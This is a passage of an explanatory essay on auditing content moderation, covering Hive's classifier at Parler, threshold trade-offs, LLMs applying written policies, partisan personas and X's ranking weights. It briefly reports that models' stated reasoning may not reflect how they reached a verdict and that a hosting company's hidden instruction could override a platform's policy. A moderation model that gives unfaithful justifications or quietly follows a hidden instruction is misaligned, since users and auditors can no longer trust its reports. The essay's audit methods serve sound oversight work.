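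A platform can also add its own forbidden words, and list words or web addresses for the software to ignore, without retraining the classifier or labeling new data. An owner who disliked a word such as "cis" could have the software flag it the same day, and outsiders would not see the list or know when it changed. Hive, the vendor, publishes its definitions, so its values are easier to inspect in this respect than its client's.

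Both companies help decide which languages are covered. Hive does not score text in Vietnamese, Thai or Ukrainian for hate, and returns −1 instead. A platform that acts only on a score of 3 will let through hateful posts in those languages unless it moderates them another way.

### One "hate" flag and two versions of Parler

Parler's adoption of Hive is close to an experiment that separates the vendor's choices from everyone else's. Until 2021, the platform depended on volunteers for moderation. Under its December guidelines (Parler, 2020), members reported violations, and unpaid jurors trained by the company reviewed the reports and referred likely violations to a panel of five for a verdict. Users could appeal. Amy Peikoff, the chief policy officer, later said this system was hard to scale as the platform grew around the 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol. It also depended on complaints,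 and members may seldom report a post that offends only outsiders.

Apple (2021) told two members of Congress in a letter that it had asked Parler on January 8, 2021, to remove specific posts and others like them, and to explain within 24 hours how it would improve its moderation. Apple cited its rule against offensive or discriminatory content and its rule that any app with users' posts must have ways to filter objectionable material, report it and block abusive users, and must publish contact details. Apple found Parler's plan insufficient and removed the app. Google also removed it, and Amazon stopped hosting the site.

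John Matze, then Parler's chief executive, first offered to explore Amazon's image recognition tool. Amazon confirmed that the tool couldn't do the same job for text, which was what Parler mostly needed. Matze hired Hive on January 18.

In its guidelines of February 14, Parler promised never to remove or filter a post because of the opinion in it, and offered filters for users who didn't want to see "trolling" content. Apple rejected the app eleven days later. Turton and Gurman (2021), in *Apple cited Nazi symbols, racist language*, quote Apple's complaint that "simple searches" turned up slurs and Nazi symbols, and describe screenshots of profile pictures with swastikas. Another attempt in March failed because of offensive usernames. Apple approved a revised version in April, and the app returned in May.

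Under the new arrangement, Parler removed posts that Hive's software flagged as incitement on every device. It hid posts flagged as "hate" only in the iPhone version, which Peikoff suggested calling "Parler Lite or Parler PG". On the web and on Android phones, readers saw a notice, "trolling content detected", and could click to show the post anyway or choose never to see such posts.

The post, the software and the flag were the same in both versions, so the difference in what readers saw came from Apple's condition, not from Hive's definition of hate or its mistakes. The web version is therefore better evidence of what Parler's leaders wanted, and they were still pressing Apple to allow the click-through on iPhones. On the reader's screen, they also changed Hive's "hate" label to "trolling", a word that suggests mischief more than prejudice. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two versions,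 and neither company published a comparison of how the two groups behaved, so we can't tell whether hiding hateful posts helped iPhone users.

Parler still named Hive, at least for detecting child sexual abuse, in the March 2025 guidelines that contain its Web-Only Filter.

### What Parler's error figures leave out

Hive and Parler said in 2021 that Hive's software passed more than 99.5% of posts and sent the rest to human moderators. Hive had contracted more than 1,000 moderators for Parler alone. Kevin Guo, Hive's chief executive, said the company's models showed that one or two posts in every 10,000 should have been caught but weren't.

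These figures sound better than they are, because most posts on any network are harmless. In a million posts, the software would flag about 5,000 for human review and miss 100 to 200 that broke the rules. If all 5,000 flagged posts broke the rules, the software would have caught 96% to 98% of violations. If only 1,000 did, it would have caught 83% to 91%. The published figures, which came from the companies themselves, don't show which is closer. Techdirt's *Parler Was Allowed Back In The Apple App Store* questioned the percentages and pointed out that Hive had declared its hate model ready only the year before.

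The figures don't cover innocent posts that the software flagged. Peikoff gave the example of her favourite artwork, a sculpture of naked figures by Stephan Sinding, which Hive flagged and Parler covered with a warning. Hive's current image categories include one for realistic nudity that excludes statues, and a client can require high scores in two categories before acting, so a platform that hides statues today is at least partly to blame.

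### What happened to Parler's posts

*Causal Insights into Parler's Content Moderation Shift* (Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh, 2025) compares Parler before and after its return. The researchers collected about 17 million later posts, from February 2021 to January 2022, and scored posts with Perspective, a Google program that rates text for toxicity, threats and similar qualities. They used a method called difference-in-differences to allow for outside events, subtracting the change on Twitter over the same period from the change on Parler.

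Parler's average toxicity score had been 0.106 above Twitter's, and the gap shrank by 0.081, or about three-quarters. The gap in profanity disappeared. The gap in threats, which had been the widest at 0.161, shrank by only 0.041, or about a quarter, even though threats and incitement were the content Parler had promised to remove for everyone. Links to conspiracy and pseudoscience sites became less common, while links to other "questionable" sources, such as propaganda and fake news, became more common, though the researchers had ratings for fewer than 3% of the links. Hive had no model for misinformation, so there was no reason to expect its software to reduce such links.

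Hidden posts probably don't fully explain the fall in toxicity, because the researchers collected posts through the same channel a web browser uses, and posts flagged as hate were still available on the web. Hive's contribution is harder to judge. The later data begin three months before the iPhone version appeared, and they also reflect new guidelines, the loss of both app stores and the end of an election. Only 432,654 of the four million accounts in the original sample supplied later posts. The others had left, fallen silent, changed their names or gone private, and some may have taken their abuse elsewhere. The study supports the claim that the people who stayed became less abusive on Parler after the combined changes.

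### Whether the categories are universal

Guo told Fox Business, in discussing the Truth Social contract, that Hive's categories were "not political" and rested on concepts "that, we think, are universal". He also said that Truth Social would not use Hive to censor political talk, since Hive had no models for that (Fox Business, *Trump 'TRUTH Social' developing content moderation practices to ensure 'family-friendly' community*, 2022).

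He was right that Hive didn't sell a detector for conservative or liberal opinions, but his larger claim is doubtful, because the table of hate levels above includes several statements that Americans argue about at elections. Vendors also define their categories differently. OpenAI's *Moderations* separates hate, which must concern a characteristic such as race or religion, from harassment, which can have any target. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* has a category called "toxic", for text that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable". A platform that bans "hate" but enforces the ban with a toxicity score is applying a different rule from the one it wrote.

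Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, measured how much such systems disagree. They built 1.3 million sentences from templates, varying the target among 125 groups. Most of the sentences were hateful, and the rest were positive or neutral. They ran the sentences through seven systems: moderation tools from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and the general language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The study did not include Hive.

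The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation tool. The systems agreed most about attacks based on sexual orientation, race and gender, and least about attacks based on education, class or shared interests. Averages ranged from 0.417 to 0.943 for sentences targeting "woke people" and from 0.588 to 0.970 for those targeting "Christians".

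Those gaps overstate the disagreement somewhat, because a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing at different companies. OpenAI's tool appeared to flag a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. But the general language models also gave yes-or-no verdicts, and the score at which their answer changed from "no" to "yes" varied with the target. For Mistral Large it was about 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", about 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. The last figure is less reliable because Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs.

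The positive sentences are more revealing because they separate the word from the sentiment. For sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people", with slurs against Black people, Claude returned scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation tool returned 0.018 to 0.142. Both results are defensible, since high scores protect readers from the word itself and low scores spare people who have reclaimed it. Mistral's tool scored praise for Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count Mistral's result as a false positive, but it would be correct under Hive's definitions, which treat praise for the Klan as hate speech of the worst kind.

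The study has limits that matter for a platform. It tested templated sentences, which real users don't write, and gave the general models no definition of hate, whereas a platform could supply its own rule. The models date from 2024, and current ones may agree more closely. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* says that the pair are now comparing the systems' verdicts with ordinary people's. It also notes that Facebook, Instagram and X don't make clear which models they use, so an outsider can't tell which results apply to those platforms.

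### An invented example of a threshold

Even a platform that agrees with all its vendor's definitions has to choose a threshold. Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts in a week and 5,000 of them break the rule against abuse. The numbers are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 50% |
| Posts removed | 3,333 | 9,000 |
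| Removed correctly | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Removed wrongly | 333 | 4,500 |
| Violations missed | 2,000 | 500 |

Lowering the threshold catches another 1,500 abusive posts but wrongly removes another 4,167 innocent ones, or about 2.8 for each abusive post caught. The low threshold is better only if a missed violation (M) does more than about 2.8 times the harm of a wrongful removal (R), and whether it does is again a moral judgment. If the abuse is crude jokes, most people would probably choose the high threshold. If it is threats that drive their targets off the site, removing and later restoring 2.8 innocent posts may seem acceptable to stop one threat. An owner could reasonably use the low threshold for threats and the high one for jokes.

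Overall accuracy does not help here. At the high threshold, the classifier makes 2,333 mistakes in a million posts, an accuracy of 99.8%. At the low threshold, it makes 5,000, or 99.5%. Software that removed nothing would have the same accuracy as the low threshold, although it would leave up every threat.

The platform could use both thresholds, automatically removing posts above the high one and having people check the 5,667 posts between them. If the reviewers judged four in five correctly, which is about the rate Hive gives for outsourced moderators, they would catch 1,200 more violations than the high threshold alone and wrongly remove about 833 more posts. That is a better result than using only the low threshold, but the platform has to pay the reviewers, and the owner still has to decide which posts they should check.

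### What an auditor should request

Campaigners once asked Parler for its policies on hate speech and disinformation, for the number of accounts it had restricted and for its policy on notifying users, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Open letter seeks transparency regarding Parler's content control practices* records. Those are sensible requests, but a count of restricted accounts doesn't reveal how many of the restrictions were mistakes. For a bought classifier, an auditor should also ask for:

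- the vendor's name, the model version and the category definitions in force at the time;
- every category in use, with its threshold and the action that follows, listed separately for the website and each app;
- a dated record of changes to these settings, since Hive applies a new threshold only to new posts, and two identical posts a day apart can meet different fates;
- the platform's own lists of forbidden and exempt words, with the name of whoever added each entry;
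- the languages in which each category works;
- the results of human review and appeals, including how often people overruled the software;
- a sample of posts with their scores, including posts that the platform left up.

Hive also sells a tool that explains its text scores. According to Hive's *Text Moderation Explanations*, the client has to enter the category and score along with the text, so the explanation doesn't give an auditor an independent check on the score.

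The sample of posts matters most, and is easy to get wrong. People who work for neither the vendor nor the platform should label it using the platform's published rule, without seeing the scores. Using the vendor's definition would show whether the software does what Hive intended, but not whether it enforces the rule that users agreed to. The sample also has to be large. At the high threshold in the invented example, a random 1,000 of the remaining posts would contain only about two violations, too few to estimate recall. It is more efficient to take extra posts from just below the threshold, where most misses are likely to be, and then weight the results to match the whole site. With Hive's text scores, the extra posts would come from levels 1 and 2, with a smaller number from level 0 to find violations the software failed to recognise at all.

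## Checking a language model that applies written policy

A policy prompt gives an owner more control than a bought classifier does. An owner can tell a language model to delete ethnic stereotypes but leave religious teaching alone, which Hive's severity levels don't allow. The model still has to interpret the owner's words, and the way it interprets them comes from the company that trained it.

### What goes into the prompt

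*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. Software combines an instruction, the policy and the post into one text. The model then returns a verdict, its written reasoning and an estimate of the probability that the post violates the policy. The platform can still set a threshold for that probability. Other models return only a verdict and reasons, so the platform has to express the trade-off between wrongful removals and missed violations in words, such as "when in doubt, leave it up".

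The example prompt in that paper also has slots for the poster's username, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. This context can prevent mistakes, for instance when members of a group use a slur among themselves. But a biography often reveals the poster's politics, so two people who post the same sentence may get different verdicts. An auditor should therefore ask for all the text the model receives, not only the rule.

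Platforms can add examples of posts that do and don't break the rule to the prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) illustrates prompts with and without such examples. The examples also carry values: if every example of abuse came from supporters of one party, the prompt could be partisan even if its wording were neutral.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and its use in 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced one of the best-known models for applying written policies. Anyone may download, modify and run it in either of two sizes, 120b and 20b. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The model has no fixed list of forbidden categories, but this kind of training teaches a model to read a policy the way one company's experts do.

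Its accuracy is hard to summarise in one number. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that, on a test with OpenAI's own labels, the larger model gave fully correct answers for 46.3% of items when it had to apply several policies at once. The ordinary model it was developed from scored 32.5%. The test is strict because one error under any policy fails the whole item. With five policies, for example, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time would score about 47% if its errors were independent. On an older public test set, the larger model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.9%, compared with 80.4% for the ordinary model.

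OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model that applies written policy, and that the model is slow and expensive to run on every post. It therefore uses a small, fast classifier to pick out the posts worth checking. A platform that copies this design brings back the older problem, because any post the classifier lets through is never checked against the written policy.

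OpenAI named four early testers, including the chat platform Discord and ROOST, which develops open-source safety tools, but they may not have used the model on live posts. The most detailed public record of a trial is *Explore gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker of the foundation that runs Wikipedia. Staff tried the smaller model in early 2026 as a way to reduce the burden on volunteer moderators. Short requests took about a second. Staff then put the model on experimental servers for users to test, and left validation and full deployment for later. The tracker also lists a plan to deploy another model, CoPE.

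The trial turned up two practical problems. OpenAI had tested the model in 14 languages, but only as a chatbot, so Wikimedia's staff concluded that they might have to run their own tests for each language. They also noted advice that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words), although the model can handle much longer ones. Many platforms' rules exceed the recommended length, and whoever shortens them makes policy by deciding which exceptions to drop, so an auditor should compare the prompt with the published rule line by line.

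Newer models do the same job. *Iris Content Guard* (November 2026) tests its own system against both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard and against Shieldstral, a much smaller model from the French company Mistral.

The largest known shift to language models is at Meta, which uses its own. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Meta wanted the models to take over more than 90% of human review for some types of content by the end of the year. Ifeng Tech (2026), a Chinese news site, adds from the same report that the models had already replaced about half of requests for human review. In November, Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the systems missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts they shouldn't have. Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026)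 reports Meta's response that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because an average can improve while the results in some languages get worse. Meta also called claims of political enforcement baseless, but an average error rate can't show whether Meta is right about that.

### One post under three policies

This example uses an invented post: "Another damn Pentecostal revival in the park on Saturday. These people are brain-damaged. Keep your kids away." The verdicts below come from reading the policies, not from running a model.

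| Policy prompt | Likely verdict | What the model has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove posts that demean people because of their race, religion, sex, disability or sexual orientation." | Remove | Whether the insult targets the worshippers or only their beliefs |
| "Remove only posts that are illegal in the United States." | Leave up | What American law forbids |
| "Keep this site family-friendly. Remove anything unsuitable for children." | Uncertain | Whether "damn" is a swear word, and whether insults are unsuitable for children |

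The owner's choice of policy matters most here, since it can determine whether the post is removed or stays up. But the policies also differ in how much they leave to the model. American law protects insults of this kind, so a competent model has little discretion under the second policy. The third doesn't specify which parents the owner has in mind, so the model has to rely on whatever its training associates with "family-friendly". An owner who writes a vague rule gives part of the decision to the model's maker, probably without meaning to.

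Changing the target of a post can reveal the influence of the model's maker. Suppose the same post complained about a Muslim prayer meeting instead. The first policy lists religion and makes no distinction between faiths, so both versions should get the same verdict. If the model removes only one, the owner's policy can't be the reason.

The maker of the model can also supply the policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made prompts, written with help from Common Sense Media, on six subjects, including graphic violence, sexual content and harmful body ideals. OpenAI calls them a starting point and encourages platforms to adapt them. A platform that uses them unchanged takes both its policy and the model that applies it from one company, much as Truth Social took its terms from a free template.

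### What the maker has already put in

Some models barely respond to the policy they are given. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tested image models under five different policies. Llama Guard, Meta's safety model, scored 100 out of 100 under one policy, 42 under another and 0 under the other three. Other models with built-in rules also did poorly when the policy changed. Built-in rules aren't the only cause, because one general-purpose model also scored 0 under a policy. If a platform used a model like Llama Guard to apply its policy, the platform's owner could rewrite that policy and see little change in what the platform removed.

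With more flexible models, the order of instructions matters. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to prioritize a system message over the developer's message, and the developer's message over the user's. A company that hosts the model for a platform could therefore add an instruction that overrides the platform's policy. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) makes a similar point about general chatbots, where a moderation rule is supposed to take effect only if it fits with the instructions above it. The paper concludes that policy prompts alone are not stable enough to do what platforms expect of them.

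The reasons a model gives are weaker evidence than they appear. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy it was asked to interpret. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses a sensible partial check, asking each model to quote the exact policy wording it relied on. A simple program could confirm that the wording appears in the policy, which would catch invented rules. But the model supplies the quotation after its verdict, so even a genuine quotation may be a justification it didn't use to reach that verdict.

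A model can also treat groups differently without any political instruction. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families on hate speech against ten groups. The largest Gemma model caught 96% of hateful posts about LGBTQ+ people but only 60% of those about Christians. Of the posts it flagged as hateful, 59% of those about LGBTQ+ people were hateful, compared with 71% of those about Christians. Half the posts in the whole test set were hateful. If the same was true for each group, the model wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the non-hateful posts about LGBTQ+ people and about a quarter of those about Christians.

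The model could tell hateful posts from innocent ones about equally well whether they were about LGBTQ+ people or Christians. The paper measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. The AUC was 0.74 for posts about LGBTQ+ people and 0.75 for posts about Christians. But the model was much more likely to flag posts about LGBTQ+ people, in effect using a lower threshold for them. Google may not have intended this. The innocent posts about LGBTQ+ people may simply have contained harsher words. A platform using the model could still end up with this difference without having chosen it.

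The choices of a model's makers can also affect what it writes about governments. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that leading American and Chinese models were significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict free expression. The study examined text that the models wrote themselves. A model that avoids criticising a king won't necessarily delete other people's criticism of him, but a platform with users in such countries would have good reason to test whether it does. The board is now working on guidance for the industry, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

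### Politically trained models and political personas

One way to make a model more partisan on purpose is to train it further on partisan text. Shangbin Feng and colleagues did this in 2023 with the small language models of the time, using left-leaning and right-leaning news and social media. They then trained each version to detect hate speech. The left-leaning versions were better at detecting hatred of groups such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning versions were better at detecting hatred of groups such as white people and men. Those models are now obsolete, but the experiment showed that political leanings in the training text can carry over into moderation even when nobody writes a partisan rule.

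The other, easier way is to tell the model who it is supposed to be. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave 200,000 invented descriptions of people to six open models, which then answered the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, the researchers kept 400 descriptions that produced extreme answers, 100 from each corner of the compass. The models then judged the same posts or memes while playing each of these characters.

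The personas hardly changed the three text models' overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, went from 80.8% without a persona to 81.3% with one. But the personas did change how readily the models flagged posts. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 31.5% of posts hateful when playing right-wing authoritarians and 36.7% when playing left-wing libertarians, a difference of about 520 posts in the 10,000-post test. This difference barely affected accuracy because the extra posts flagged correctly roughly cancelled out the extra posts flagged by mistake.

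The researchers then compared 200 personas from the far economic left with 200 from the far economic right, using 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. Annotators had labelled all of these posts hateful. The table gives the share that two versions of Llama 3.1 recognised as hateful.

| Target of the attack | 8B model, left personas | 8B model, right personas | 70B model, left personas | 70B model, right personas |
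|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Democrats | 55% | 42% | 65% | 49% |
| Republicans | 51% | 41% | 56% | 68% |
| Right-wingers | 57% | 43% | 63% | 76% |

The smaller model was stricter about everything when given a left-wing persona. The larger one and Qwen2.5-32B were stricter about attacks on their persona's own side. University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), published after the study appeared in a journal, says the models judged "criticism" of their own side more harshly. That slightly overstates the result, since every post in the test was supposed to be hateful. The experiment shows partisan gaps in what the models missed, but it can't show whether a model with a right-wing persona would also delete fair criticism of Republicans. The paper's comparison also doesn't include a model without a persona, so it doesn't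 show which side's persona changed the model's usual behaviour more.

In Debevc and colleagues' hate speech test, the choice of political persona, its wording and the surrounding context each shifted the average score by only 0.02 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they measured those shifts over all ten target groups together, so a persona that was stricter about some groups and more lenient about others could have left the average almost unchanged. Their posts also concerned race, religion, sex and sexuality, while the clearest partisan effect in Civelli and colleagues' study came from attacks on political camps. Despite their apparent conflict, the two studies are compatible if personas matter most when a post is about politics.

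### How far an owner can steer

Questionnaire experiments by Debevc and colleagues suggest that steering works only in part. The researchers told models to answer the Political Compass Test as left-wing authoritarians. Without the smallest model, which showed no political signal, 74% of the economic answers went left as requested, but only 48% of the social answers went in the authoritarian direction, slightly worse than chance. Refusals don't explain this, because the models almost always answered. An owner who tried the same thing would see fluent replies and might not notice that half the instruction had failed.

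Telling the largest Gemma model to be a centrist made its opinions milder but not much more balanced. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 21% of economic statements, down from 61%. Yet 64% of its economic answers still leaned left, compared with 71% before, and its social answers leaned libertarian as often as before. A line such as "be politically neutral" in a policy prompt may have the same effect, though nobody has shown that the effect carries over from questionnaires to content moderation.

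Some owners prefer to start from an "uncensored" model, one with little of the training that makes chatbots refuse harmful requests. They believe safety training introduces bias, so a model without it should be more objective. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) tested that idea on hate speech. Safety-trained models scored 69.0% on a measure the paper calls strict accuracy, and uncensored models scored 64.1%. Political personas also swayed the uncensored models more easily.

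The size of the accuracy gap deserves some caution. In their preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) reported 78.7% accuracy for the safety-trained models, a lead of 14.6 points, but the lead shrank to 4.9 points in the published version. They also now attribute the difference to the models as deployed, rather than to safety training alone, since two such models can differ in other ways. All the models did badly with irony, and all were overconfident, so a platform shouldn't base a removal threshold on a model's stated confidence.

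Removing safety training doesn't make a model neutral. The model keeps the leanings it picked up from its training text, and whoever writes the prompt gains more influence over it. Some owners would see this as an advantage, and it is one if they only want their own rule followed. Users who distrust the owner should see it as a disadvantage, because the maker's safety training at least limits what the owner can do.

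### Whether any of this applies to real platforms

An engineer at a platform could fairly object that nobody moderates this way, because a real prompt gives the model a detailed rule and doesn't assign it a persona such as a Marxist schoolteacher. Researchers also picked the most extreme personas they could find so that any effect would be easy to see. With a precise policy, a persona might well have almost no effect on the model's decisions.

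The objection is right that none of these experiments shows how many posts a live platform treats unfairly, and the percentages above shouldn't be read as estimates of that. It is less convincing about whether the effect can occur at all. Many of the 200,000 descriptions were of ordinary people, such as teachers and musicians, and the models inferred political views from them. A platform might plausibly open its prompt with "You are a moderator for a patriotic Christian community" or "You help to keep a safe space for marginalised people". Either sentence could work as a persona even though it describes the site accurately. A platform can check by running the same posts with and without that sentence.

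### The two-way swap test

The most useful check on a policy prompt is to vary the policy and the model separately. An auditor first tries different policies on the same model to see how much the platform owner's text affects moderation decisions. The auditor then gives one policy to models from different makers to see how much the decisions depend on who made the model.

The posts should be borderline, because almost any model will remove a death threat and keep a cake recipe. They should also come in matched pairs that differ only in the target, like the Pentecostal and Muslim versions of the invented post. *Case as Judge* (2026) points out that small changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions on the same posts. So the auditor should also get a baseline by rewording the policy without changing its meaning and counting how many verdicts flip.

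Suppose an auditor runs 400 such posts and gets these invented results:

| What changes | Verdicts that flip |
|---|---|
| Only the policy's wording, with the same meaning | 20 |
| The policy, from "protect listed groups" to "remove only unlawful speech" | 140 |
| The model, with the policy unchanged | 60 |

The owner's policy has the largest effect here, but changing the model also changes three times as many verdicts as rewording the policy does. The auditor should next check which posts flipped. If the 60 that flipped with the change of model are spread evenly over all the groups, the second model is probably just stricter or less reliable. If 45 of them are attacks on Christians, the two makers' models differ about Christians in particular, and the platform should state its rule more clearly. The auditor can then add a sentence to the rule and repeat the test. If that reduces the 60 to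 about 20, the owner now decides most of the verdicts that had depended on the choice of model.

Debevc and colleagues' figures show why the second half of the test is worth running. When the models were given no persona, the share of hateful posts about Muslims that they caught ranged from 24% for the smallest Qwen model to 69% for the largest Gemma. Even within the Qwen family, the smallest and largest models differed by 40 percentage points. A platform that switched to a cheaper model could change what its users see far more than it would by editing a clause, without changing its published rules.

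A flipped verdict shows only that a layer changed the outcome. People still have to label the posts to find out which verdict was right, as with a bought classifier. The platform also has to repeat the test whenever the model changes. A platform that runs its own copy of an open model decides when that happens, but one that rents a model over the internet may get a new version on the maker's schedule.

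*Case as Judge* proposes making decisions depend less on the policy's wording. The platform keeps the model fixed, gives it a library of past cases with their verdicts, and changes policy by relabelling cases. That should make decisions steadier, but the choice of cases would then reflect the owner's values, so an auditor would need to see the library.

Outsiders can run the full test only if the platform discloses both its prompt and its model. With the prompt alone, they can try it on several open models and see how widely the verdicts vary, which at least shows how much the rule leaves to interpretation. Meta is harder to check because it writes the policy and makes the model. An outsider who finds a lopsided pattern in its removals can't tell whether the policy or the model produced it, although Meta is responsible for both.

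## Checking ranking and hidden limits on reach: the case of X

Most people see whatever a platform's ranking software puts near the top of their feed. A post that ranks low may reach almost nobody, even though it is still online and the platform can truthfully say that it removed nothing. Ranking is therefore a form of moderation, and it is harder to check than removal.

Users who suspect demotion usually have poor evidence. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey in which 44% of users who diagnosed their own shadow-ban relied on a drop in engagement, and 42% looked for their posts from a second account. Engagement can also drop because a post is dull or because it is a public holiday.

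Silently demoting a post may spare readers an insult, but it doesn't teach the author the rule. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes an earlier study of Facebook comments. When Facebook removed a comment and told its author, the author became less likely to post similar ones, but quietly hiding comments had no significant effect on authors. The paper's own trials, with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, also found no change in behaviour.

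### X's policy of limiting reach

X openly demotes some posts. In November 2022, weeks after buying Twitter, Musk announced a policy of "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach", under which hateful posts would stay up but lose promotion and advertising. In April 2023 the company began putting a visible notice on some of the posts it limited. Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) quotes a more recent X statement about labels on accounts and posts "that might limit visibility".

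The policy can reasonably be defended because people can still link to a demoted post, quote it and argue with it, and a promise of free speech arguably never included free promotion. But authors can't appeal against a demotion they don't know about, and an owner can demote many more posts without an outcry than he could delete.

A post's low position in a feed doesn't prove that X demoted it, since some posts have to come last in any ranking. An auditor needs to know whether the software predicted that this particular user would ignore the post, or whether somebody at X decided to rank posts of that kind lower.

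### How the For You feed chooses posts

X publishes code for "For You", the feed that users see by default. X (2026), in the description that accompanied the May version, sets out roughly these steps:

1. The software gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, and searches for posts by strangers that match the user's past behaviour.
2. It drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts or containing words that the user has muted.
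3. A model called Phoenix, adapted from X's Grok language model, estimates how likely this user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it, block its author, report it and so on.
4. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones.
5. The software adjusts the scores, for example by marking down an author's second and third posts.
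6. It selects the posts with the highest scores, and a visibility filter removes any that X has classed as spam, gore or other unwanted material.

Accounts of this system differ on how many reactions the model predicts, partly because the number has grown. X's May description lists 15. *For You Algorithm Deep Dive* (dicemanorama, 2026), an independent guide to the same release, counts 19 in the code. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on an AI-assisted reading of the August version, counts about 60.

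According to JOPR, the software starts with a few thousand posts, selects 50 and shows 35. The surplus leaves room for the visibility filter, which can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it. The filter applies 26 fewer checks when the user follows the author. Some of the extra checks on posts from other accounts use spam classifiers tuned to favor recall over precision. In the terms used earlier, X gives R, the harm from a wrongful removal, a lower value when the user doesn't follow the author. That choice is defensible, but it means a post can be visible to the author's followers and missing from everyone else's feed.

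X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That may be true of what Phoenix takes in, but people still chose the weights and adjustments, so their preferences remain in the system. For instance, JOPR found that the software multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75 and the score of an author's second post in the same feed by 0.625.

### How a weight can reverse the order

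Suppose Post A is a photograph of a repaired bridge and Post B insults the party that voted against the repair. The weights in this example are invented: a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report either −100 or −50.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a report | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Score with a report weight of −100 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
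| Score with a report weight of −50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

With the heavier penalty, Post A scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.20 and ranks first. Halving the penalty puts the insult first. The order changes at a penalty weight of about −83. Neither post breaks a rule and X would remove neither, so a count of removals wouldn't show the change. Many replies to the insult may also be angry, but the formula gives angry and friendly replies the same weight.

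X's own weights in August also counted a reply ten times as much as a like. JOPR reports 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report. According to Social Media Today, *Business Insider* reporter Truman Dickerson found the same values for replies and copied links. With those weights, Post A would score −0.084 and Post B −0.661, and the software would rank both below every post with a positive score. In reality, users are presumably much less likely to report a post than the invented probabilities assume.

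Some users divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR explains that this is wrong because the formula uses the model's prediction of what a given viewer will do, not a count of what other people have done. Mass reporting therefore doesn't subtract points directly, though it could still affect the model's later training or trigger a separate safety check.

The weights also change. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, found that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in an update after November 24. In the same update, the software checks whether a post is labelled as fishing for replies, and according to X's description, predicted replies to labelled posts don't count. Mick couldn't confirm that this rule is in force, because one switch isn't in the public code. If it is in force, labelling Post B would lower its score from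 0.35 to −0.15 in the version with the lighter penalty. An auditor investigating a complaint about a particular post therefore needs the weights from the day the post appeared.

### Grox and its missing prompts

Grox is the part of the system that classifies posts. It looks for spam, assigns topics and checks posts against X's rules. According to dicemanorama, Grox uses Grok models that can process text and images together, runs a quick screen before a fuller safety check, and has a separate spam check for accounts with few followers.

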